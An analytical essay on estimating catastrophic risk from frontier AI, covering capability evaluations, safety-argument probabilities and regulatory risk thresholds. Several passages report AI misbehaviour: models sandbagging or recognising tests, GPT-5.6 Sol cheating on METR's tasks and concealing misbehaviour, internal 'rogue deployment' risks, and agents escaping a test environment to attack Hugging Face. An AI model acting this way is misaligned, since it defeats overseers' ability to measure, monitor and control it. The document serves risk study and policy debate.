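An experiment can show whether a model helps people in practice, which a written test cannot. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

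Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Over the eight weeks, the AI users grew less convinced that the models were helping, while those without AI grew more convinced that models would have helped them.

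This is good evidence against a dramatic effect but much weaker evidence against a moderate one, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks in an analysis devised after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

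The trial probably made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because the laboratory was fully equipped, nobody had to obtain materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. It probably also made AI look less useful, because participants could not study outside the sessions and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

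The models were also from mid-2025. Anthropic's CB-1 judgement concerns a model released more than a year later and people with a basic technical background, many of whom would know more than these novices, so the two findings are compatible. The trial suggests that the models of summer 2025 gave complete beginners little help, and it should lower confidence that a high score on a biology test leads to success in the lab. It can't show that the next model will help as little.

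### How evaluators miss an ability

If a test is too easy, all the strong models score near the maximum and the evaluator can't tell them apart. A cluster of high scores, as in Anthropic's influence test, is a sign of this. An easy test can raise a false alarm, but more worryingly, people stop believing it. Once several harmless models have "failed", developers have an excuse to ignore the next failure.

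A model may also have an ability that the test doesn't reveal. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through better instructions, more computing time or software tools. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, so an evaluator who lets the router choose may test the weaker, fast model. METR assessed the reasoning model.

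METR took similar care with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a model trained in compaction, a technique that lets it work coherently on one task over millions of tokens. METR therefore replaced its usual set-up with OpenAI's own Codex software and with a simple compaction tool. Both seemed to do worse, and with Codex the estimated time horizon was under an hour. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for other kinds of work. Raising the budget beyond 5 million tokens per attempt helped only modestly. These checks make it less likely that the model has a large hidden ability, but they cover only the tools that existed in November 2025. Someone could build a better tool a year later and use it with the same model. The usual sign of this is a sharp rise in the score of an unchanged model.

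People can disagree about what counts as the model's own failure. Zvi discusses a 24-hour research test costing $10,000, in which Opus 5 spent eight hours idle. He objects that no sensible user would have let this happen, and that "what matters is what a smart user can elicit". He is clearly right about threats involving a skilled attacker, but the idle hours are a relevant weakness if the threat is a model acting without people.

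A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise its tasks as tests. An automated monitor, with human review, checked samples of the model's written reasoning and flagged seven runs for signs of sandbagging, all of which turned out to be false alarms. In an earlier check, the same monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples. METR admitted that it might not have found direct evidence of sandbagging even if it had taken place.

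METR's better argument was that several kinds of evidence agreed. If a model hid its ability only on METR's tasks, its scores there would be oddly low compared with its results elsewhere and with what the developer expected from the amount of training. METR saw no such gap. This check is less useful if a model underperforms everywhere, or if its written reasoning is no longer a reliable record of how it reached its answers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

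Finally, a test can run out of difficult tasks. In November 2025, METR estimated the longest horizon its task set could measure by constructing an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent. The imaginary agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 and a half after METR removed seven tasks with apparent faults. METR's worst case for April was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, which it might not have been able to measure if it had come true. By February, METR (2026) said that it had to build much longer tasks.

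### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows several of these problems together. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR scored the cheating attempts in three ways.

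| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by contrast, counting cheating as success had raised the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes. The effect differs partly because a strong model passes most of the short tasks, so a few long ones largely determine its horizon. Suppose a model completes 45% of its attempts at 12-hour tasks honestly, cheats successfully on 40% and fails the other 15%. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if those attempts are excluded and 85% if cheating counts as success. With METR's formula and a gentle slope of b = 0.6, roughly what Claude Opus 4.6's two horizons imply, those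 rates give horizons of about 9, 75 and 216 hours. This invented example uses a single task length, but its spread is almost the same as in METR's results.

None of the scoring rules is clearly right for judging danger. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with engineering it didn't do, although finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems is itself a skill that matters for cyberattacks. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

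Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A safety argument needs to use the highest horizon consistent with the evidence. When METR left out the cheating, the highest was 11,400 hours, or more than five working years, which leaves no useful margin below the dangerous level. METR said that none of the numbers was a robust measurement.

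METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, both of which suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This judgement is reasonable and probably correct, but it provides much less assurance than METR's assessment in November, which had a measured horizon, an explicit margin and a six-month forecast. It also relies on other frontier models being safe, and METR's tasks could barely measure the abilities of the best of those.

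Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI had noticed, kept records and told METR about internal incidents. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. Both inferences are sensible, but together they mean that a clean result from a later model would be weak evidence of safety unless METR also knew how OpenAI had trained it.

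### Testing companies as well as models

METR now wants to examine whole developers. Its *Progress Report March* (2026) describes a first exercise, in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. This is compatible with METR's view in November that OpenAI's next agents were very unlikely to be able to replicate and survive in the outside world. An agent hiding on its developer's own computers doesn't have to earn money or evade the police, so the lack of those abilities offers little protection against it.

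Another reason to look beyond single models is that evaluations of them can be months apart. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation reports between those for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (26 June 2026). The November forecast covered six months, so it had expired five weeks before the June report. The company-wide exercise of February and March filled part of the gap. METR proposes to study developers' internal incidents, whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the development of its successors. It needs access to developers' records to do this.

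## Turning the evidence into a probability

Developers and evaluators tend to describe the risk from a model in words such as "very low", but weighing that risk against the drawbacks of a law requires at least a rough number. People estimate the existential risk from the next generation by counting the models that have caused no catastrophe, judging how likely the safety argument is to be wrong, or dividing a long-run forecast among the generations it covers. All three methods have serious faults, and long-run forecasts alone give answers that differ by a factor of about a thousand.

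### The safe record

Epoch AI lists 26 models that set a new record on its capabilities index between GPT-4 and September 2026, and none of them caused an existential catastrophe. If each had the same chance p of causing one, independently of the others, the chance that none did would be (1 − p)^26. This falls below 5% when p exceeds about 11%, so the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 11% per model.

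The exact count matters little. Zvi's *AI #195* covers two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but adding a 27th record-setter would lower the bound by less than half a percentage point. Getting the bound below 0.1% would require about 3,000 models in a row without a catastrophe, which would take 400 years at one every seven weeks.

The record gives an upper bound on the risk, not a best guess. If the risk were 10% per model, the chance of 26 safe models would be 6%. At 1% it would be 77%, and at 0.01% it would be 99.7%. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk as high as 10%, but it barely helps distinguish 1% from 0.01%, and much of the disagreement is about risks in that range.

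Another year without a disaster would also be only weak evidence that the risk is low. Someone who thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 4% or 0.1% should still give the 4% figure a 49% chance after such a year. Zvi, in *AI #194*, expects people to declare the worriers discredited if 2027 passes normally. He thinks the worriers should lose some credibility, about as much as the forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, when he gave Donald Trump a better chance than others did.

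The calculation also assumes that every model carries the same risk, although the later ones are far more capable. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, sketches a curve on which the risk rises as models get larger, then levels off if larger models eventually stop gaining abilities. He drew it by hand because nobody knows its shape. If the frontier is still near the bottom of the curve, 26 safe models are only weak evidence that much larger ones will be safe.

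Extinction raises a further problem, because nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who looks back on the history of AI will find that humanity has survived so far, even if the risk was high. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how this problem undermined a particle collider safety argument that relied partly on the Earth's survival. Smaller disasters leave witnesses, so the safe record is better evidence about events that kill fifty people than about extinction.

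Ord and colleagues recommend checking an estimate for a huge disaster against the smaller, more common disasters that the same theory predicts. A new forecasting project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, does something similar. Its AI forecasters estimate the chance of harms ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

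The most relevant small disaster so far is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 took part in the attack. Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to the introduction to his lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he thinks the events followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

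Two writers in Breakthrough Journal gave a more ordinary explanation in November 2026. Training had rewarded the agents for cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, in a poorly secured environment with the usual safeguards deliberately switched off. Both accounts can be true. If bad training and weak security were the causes, other companies can make the same mistakes with a more capable model.

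### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, tried a different method when GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 were the current models. He was fairly sure that the next generation would be safe, but he thought nobody could be more than 99.9% confident in any of the four assumptions behind that view:

1. Capabilities will stay on the predicted curve, with no sudden jump between GPT-5 and GPT-6.
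2. Current models are not hiding their true abilities.
3. A model at the predicted level could not take over the world.
4. Nobody has overlooked some other way to be disastrously wrong.

Four doubts of 0.1% each add up to 0.4%. Dickens concluded that nobody could put the chance of the next generation of models leading inevitably to everyone's death below that.

But 0.4% is the chance that an assumption fails, and a failed assumption would not necessarily lead to disaster. A model could turn out far more capable than the curve predicted and still have no way of taking over, or no tendency to try. In the spring of 2026, for example, AI hacking ability improved faster than the UK AI Security Institute's trend without causing a global catastrophe.

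Adding the probabilities also assumes that the failures rarely overlap. If models were hiding their abilities, the curve would be wrong too, and Dickens would have counted one mistake twice. With complete overlap, the total would be only 0.1%. But Dickens chose the 99.9% ceiling by judgement, and someone who is only 99% sure of each assumption gets almost 4%.

Ord and colleagues provide the missing step. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

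P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report can estimate only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. P(X | not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in its argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is also one in a thousand. The overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

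For Dickens's case, suppose the risk is practically zero if all four assumptions hold, and the chance of disaster is 10% if at least one fails. The chance of at least one failing is 0.4%, so the risk from the next generation is 0.4% × 10%, or 0.04%. The 10% is only an illustration, and different inputs would change the answer a great deal.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Disaster follows 1 flaw in 100 | 1 flaw in 10 | 1 flaw in 2 |
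|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 4% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

There is evidence about how often expert arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The share of flawed papers is higher, since many are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

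Such mistakes happen even when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium. The collider argument took about 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion per year. Even if the chance of a mistake at each step was only one in 10,000, the chance of at least one mistake was 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the argument was meant to establish. The argument did contain a flaw, the one about survival, and the collider ran for five years before anyone corrected it. The corrected estimate was below one in a trillion, so this was also a case where the argument was flawed but the collider was safe.

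A very small probability estimate can therefore reflect an expert's confidence in a theory more than the risk itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, though Mangano may well be right that the collider is safe.

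Arguments about AI are less reliable than those about colliders because they have no comparable theory behind them. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recommends the example of the atomic bomb physicists who asked in 1942 whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that they could not. Nobody can do a similar calculation to show whether a model with a 50-hour time horizon could take over a country.

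Ord and colleagues suggest assessing an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. In METR's argument, the theory is that an AI system that fails at long projects can't take over. The model uses time horizons as a proxy for ability on such projects, and the calculation is the fitted trend. If someone is 98% sure of the theory, 98% sure of the model and 99.9% sure of the calculation, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 4%. Nearly all of that doubt comes from the theory and the model, so checking the arithmetic again would barely reduce it.

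Recent experience makes 4% easier to defend than 0.4%. Anthropic had to raise its rating for misalignment risk in September, and Claude Mythos Preview exceeded METR's worst case for OpenAI's models. Neither mistake led to disaster, but both show that careful people get these assessments wrong fairly often.

The chance that a flaw leads to disaster is harder to estimate. Baum splits the risk into the chance that a system can take over and the chance that, if it can, it does so with catastrophic results. He lists six abilities a system might need to take over: strategy, manipulating people, hacking, technological research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. A seventh characteristic, dangerous goals, determines what the system would do with these abilities.

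In 2024, Baum thought there was a low, perhaps very low, chance that existing language models could take over. They were poor at planning, arguably the most important ability in his view, and they hacked or did research mainly as tools for people. He would not put the chance at zero because the models might have undiscovered abilities, might be hiding what they could do, or might need less ability to take over than he supposed. These reasons are close to three of Dickens's four doubts. Baum expected models that were only slightly better to be similarly safe.

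Baum's conclusion was reasonable when he wrote it, but much of the evidence for it is now out of date. He wrote that models doing most of the leading AI research would be a much bigger concern. Anthropic now reports that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research and development work, and OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face attack without anyone asking them to. Baum recommended watching for these changes and regulating more aggressively if they appeared.

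If an argument puts the risk near zero, nearly any mistake in it would mean the risk is higher than estimated, because there is almost no room for it to be lower. Doubt about the argument could lower the estimate as easily as raise it if the original estimate were, say, 50%.

A better way to reduce the risk is to find a second argument that does not fail for the same reasons. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three layers: black holes should decay, stable ones should not be able to shed their electric charge, and stable neutral ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers still see. For an AI model, evidence that it lacks an ability can be combined with evidence that its developer would catch it misbehaving. If each argument has a 4% chance of failing and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.16%. But a model that deceives its testers could make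 both arguments fail, so the true chance is probably higher.

### Dividing up a long-run forecast

Many public estimates cover a decade or more. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. If a new generation arrives every four months, there will be 30 in ten years. If each carries the same risk p, a total risk of 10% means (1 − p)^30 = 0.9, so p is about 0.35%.

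Other forecasts give very different results. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, and that in 2024 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% over thirty years. Harford reports that the AI forecasters put the chance of about a billion deaths by 2030 at under 0.5%. The two lowest rows in the table come from a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* discusses.

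| Forecast | Generations at three a year | Average risk for each |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: 15% in 3 years (loss of control) | 9 | 1.8% |
| Hubinger: over 10% in 10 years (extinction) | 30 | over 0.35% |
| Hinton: 10–20% in 30 years (extinction) | 90 | 0.12–0.25% |
| AI forecasters: under 0.5% by 2030 (a billion deaths) | about 12 | under 0.04% |
| Tournament AI experts: 3% by 2100 (extinction) | about 230 | 0.013% |
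| Tournament forecasting specialists: 0.38% by 2100 (extinction) | about 230 | 0.0016% |

The disagreement among these people is too large to be explained by differences in definition, even though they were not all predicting the same event and nobody knows whether models will still be released three times a year in 2080.

The averages also hide how the risk is spread over time. Inc. Russia reports that in September Christiano gave a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, which implies about 6% in each of the second and third years. He has since grown more worried about the near term. In November he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "material risk even within the next six to 18 months", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast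 With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Patel summarising Christiano's view as a one-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year.

If that is right, most of the risk may come from the first models to automate AI research. If half of Hubinger's 10% falls on the next three generations, each of them carries a risk of about 1.7%, and each of the other 27 carries about 0.2%. The average of 0.35% would then be far too low for the models that lawmakers have to think about now.

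A forecast also depends on what its author expects governments to do. Christiano puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can, which is not a forecast of what will happen. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader of Hanania pointed out that optimistic forecasters may be predicting that regulation will prevent a disaster. If so, citing their low numbers as a reason not to regulate is circular, because those numbers already assume regulation.

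### How small risks add up

If p₁ is the risk from the next generation, p₂ the risk from the one after it, and so on, each assuming that humanity has survived until then, the total risk over n generations is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

| Risk per generation | After 3 (one year) | After 10 | After 30 (ten years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04%, constant | 0.12% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.4%, constant | 1.2% | 3.9% | 11% |
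| 0.04% at first, rising by a fifth each time | 0.15% | 1.0% | 38% |

The top and bottom rows are almost identical during the first year, but by the thirtieth generation the risk from a single model in the bottom row has grown to about 8%. Someone who looked only at the next model would have judged both paths equally safe.

The constant rows may overstate the total risk, though, because the same doubt often applies to successive generations. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the case for safety is badly mistaken, in which case every generation carries a 10% risk, and otherwise there is none. The risk from the next generation is 0.4%, as in the middle row. But after 30 generations the total is only 3.8%, because it can never exceed the 4% chance that the case is mistaken. Dickens's third assumption involves this kind of shared doubt, since if today's kind of model can't take over, later releases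 of the same kind can't either. His first assumption, about sudden jumps, has to hold again for each generation.

The same example shows why an average can mislead. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6% but objects to relying on averages when the inputs span several orders of magnitude. Most possible worlds may be much safer than the average because a few dangerous ones pull it up. But a person who can't tell which world they live in still has to plan for the average risk.

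### The case against using such numbers

In their Normal Tech essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should give these probabilities no weight. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids from the frequency of small ones and the physics of impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI risk. That leaves personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a high estimate among AI experts was at least a hundred times a low one among forecasting specialists, even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other. Christiano admits that he has no quantitative model, according to Fakti.bg.

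A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet with a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has reason to guess high.

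They also suspect bias, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* adds that AI companies preparing to sell shares gain from making their products seem all-powerful. Baum thinks such behaviour is plausible but notes that companies have usually played down their products' dangers to avoid regulation.

In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding a preface in which they say the newer estimates are no more rigorous. They support forecasts of things people can check, such as AI's effects on the economy, and they do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead. Their main political point is that a government must justify restricting people's freedom on grounds that reasonable people can accept, and that a guess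 does not meet this standard.

Their criticism of long-run forecasts is largely convincing, because a lawmaker can't learn what the risk is from a table whose highest figure is a thousand times its lowest. The criticism is less damaging to the method of Ord and colleagues. There may be no past cases of extinction by AI, but experts' safety arguments have been wrong many times, and those cases provide some basis for estimating P(not A), although P(X | not A) is still a guess.

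The criticism also applies to anyone who calls the risk negligible, since that is also a claim about probability. Aryeh Englander made this point in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. In a note to the essay, they say that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates, and that they would examine low estimates just as closely if anyone used those to argue for restrictions. Someone can accept this view of the burden of proof without believing that the risk is low.

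Governments also have to make decisions with poor numbers in other fields. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without large statistical trials. Rough expert judgement was the best evidence available, and launching was as much a choice as waiting. However, the engineers understood how their rocket might fail, while no one can say how a future AI model might.

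The essay in Breakthrough Journal, written by longtime opponents of apocalyptic claims about the environment, criticises both the probability estimates and the use of extinction as the standard for AI safety. It calls for analysts to examine each route to catastrophe and its assumptions instead of debating a single probability of doom. As an example, it cites a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people or more. The essay presents the misuse of AI by governments and criminals as a more obvious danger than extinction.

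They are right about the standard, at least for most laws, but a lower threshold makes waiting harder to defend. They also find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, but that is little reassurance about harm during training and testing, when the Hugging Face attack happened.

### Deciding without a reliable number

A decision-maker often doesn't need a precise probability. In a comment on Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher who works on models of AI risk suggests first settling how high the risk would have to be to change the decision, then asking only whether it is above or below that level. If a measure is worth taking at any risk above 0.01%, the decision is the same whether the true figure is 0.04% or 0.4%.

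Ord and colleagues' formula can then be used in reverse, to find how small the chance of disaster after a flaw must be. Suppose a government would tolerate a 0.01% existential risk from the next generation. If the safety argument has a 4% chance of being flawed, the chance that a flaw leads to disaster must be below 1 in 400. If the argument has a 0.4% chance of being flawed, that chance must be below 1 in 40. Anyone who calls the risk acceptable should be able to explain why a flaw would so rarely lead to disaster, perhaps because the developer would notice the model's behaviour in time and could shut it down.

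Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They argue in Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that governments have long spent too little on protection against pandemics and cyberattacks. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for pandemics for one or two dollars per person per year. That spending would be worthwhile even if AI never helped anyone make a virus, and more so if it did. Englander says the chosen policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high, but better vaccines would do little to stop an AI system that had escaped its developer's control.

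## Deciding what probability is small enough to ignore

Whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on the stakes and the alternatives. A shop can ignore a 0.04% chance that its website will go down tonight, but few people would board an aircraft with a 0.04% chance of crashing. A patient with a fatal disease may sensibly accept an operation that kills one person in twenty, while a healthy person would be foolish to accept it.

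Whether a risk is small enough to ignore also depends on how much it costs to reduce. Suppose the next model carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction, and a billion dollars of extra safety work would halve it. In a world of eight billion people, that work would save 400,000 lives on average, at $2,500 each. A government that routinely spends far more than that to save a life would be inconsistent if it ignored the risk. Ignoring it might be reasonable if the only way to halve it were to give up AI permanently.

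### Limits in other industries

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three regions. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that handle dangerous chemicals, an operator must reduce an intolerable risk "almost irrespective of cost". For a broadly acceptable risk, following up-to-date good practice is usually enough. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that in practice this means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

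HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* classes a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The upper limit for workers, who chose the job and earn a wage from it, is 1 in 1,000.

Nuclear regulators also limit how often a reactor may fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for severe damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If 400 reactors each just met this benchmark, one core would be severely damaged about every 25 years. This need not kill anyone, because the containment building may hold. The operator has to produce the risk estimates. For example, EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* compares the estimated risks of a new British reactor design with targets at the broadly acceptable level.

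In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. That is one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025).

Many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, the yearly chance that one person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event with many deaths. Regulators often show societal risk on a curve, where the highest acceptable frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. The best-known point on such a curve from Britain's Health and Safety Executive is that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen at any one site no more than once in 5,000 years. Estimates from the 2000s put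 about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites over that limit.

Several AI laws also set the threshold for catastrophe at about 50 deaths. If a regulator treated the whole frontier AI industry as one hazardous site and expected three generations of models a year, the British criterion would allow each generation a 1-in-15,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

Another country might choose a very different number. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly risk of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The British limit for transporting dangerous substances was at the lenient end, and the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels was at the strict end. The Swiss regulator found even 1 in a billion unacceptable. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have worked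 them out from costs and benefits, so the limits are less well founded than such precise figures make them look.

### What carries over to AI

Several of these regulators' practices would be useful for AI regardless of the numbers used. They set the limit before anyone estimates the risk, and they require the operator to show that its plant meets the limit. In the ALARP region, they also keep asking whether any cheap improvement remains.

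Regulators also keep track of the total risk. US regulators once allowed a rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (flying debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A developer that accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk from each of biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control has in effect accepted a total risk of 3 in 10,000.

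Evaluators can also divide a risk into steps. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration considers how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely the malfunction is to harm the patient, and how many patients use the device. An AI evaluator could similarly estimate the probability of each step in a biological attack, but would have to guess some of the probabilities.

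The main difficulty in applying aviation's probability thresholds to AI is that the probability of an AI failure is harder to estimate. Aircraft engineers have records of millions of flights and can test each part until it breaks. AI developers have no comparable record of failures, and a model, unlike an engine part, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Extending a societal-risk curve to extinction also gives an unusable limit. If the tolerable frequency falls tenfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, Britain's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths becomes 1 in 800 billion a year for eight billion deaths. No safety argument could establish a probability that small, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far larger. Regulators drew these curves for accidents that a country can survive and learn from.

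### Expected deaths and the 1-in-10,000 exchange

The limit for individuals is easier to apply, because a risk of extinction is also a risk of death for every person on Earth. Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by eight billion. The last column of the table compares each person's yearly risk, assuming three generations of models a year, with Britain's upper limit for the public.

| Extinction risk per generation | Expected deaths | Yearly risk compared with the British limit |
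|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 32 million | 120 times |
| 0.04% | 3.2 million | 12 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 3 times |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 3% of it |

A risk of 1 in a million per generation is within the limit but still three times the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable.

In 2024 a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Joseph Miller, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, how low the risk would have to be for him to accept ending a pause. He answered that AI's benefits would justify a roughly 1 in 10,000 risk of human extinction with every new GPT. He guessed that the risk from GPT-5 was about the same, so he could have accepted releasing that model and then pausing. Another commenter called this "wild", since it meant 800,000 expected deaths, more than malaria caused in 2022. Someone else replied that any civilisation-scale choice involves huge numbers of lives,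 so the figure was not much use.

A 1 in 10,000 risk is not negligible, because nobody would ignore a product expected to kill 800,000 people. The risk could still be acceptable, depending on how many lives the model would save.

The annual risk that Miller's answer allows also depends on what counts as a generation. OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5 about 29 months apart, and a 1 in 10,000 risk over that period is about 1 in 24,000 a year, well below the British limit for individuals. If there were three generations a year, the same tolerance would allow a risk of about 3 in 10,000 a year, three times the limit.

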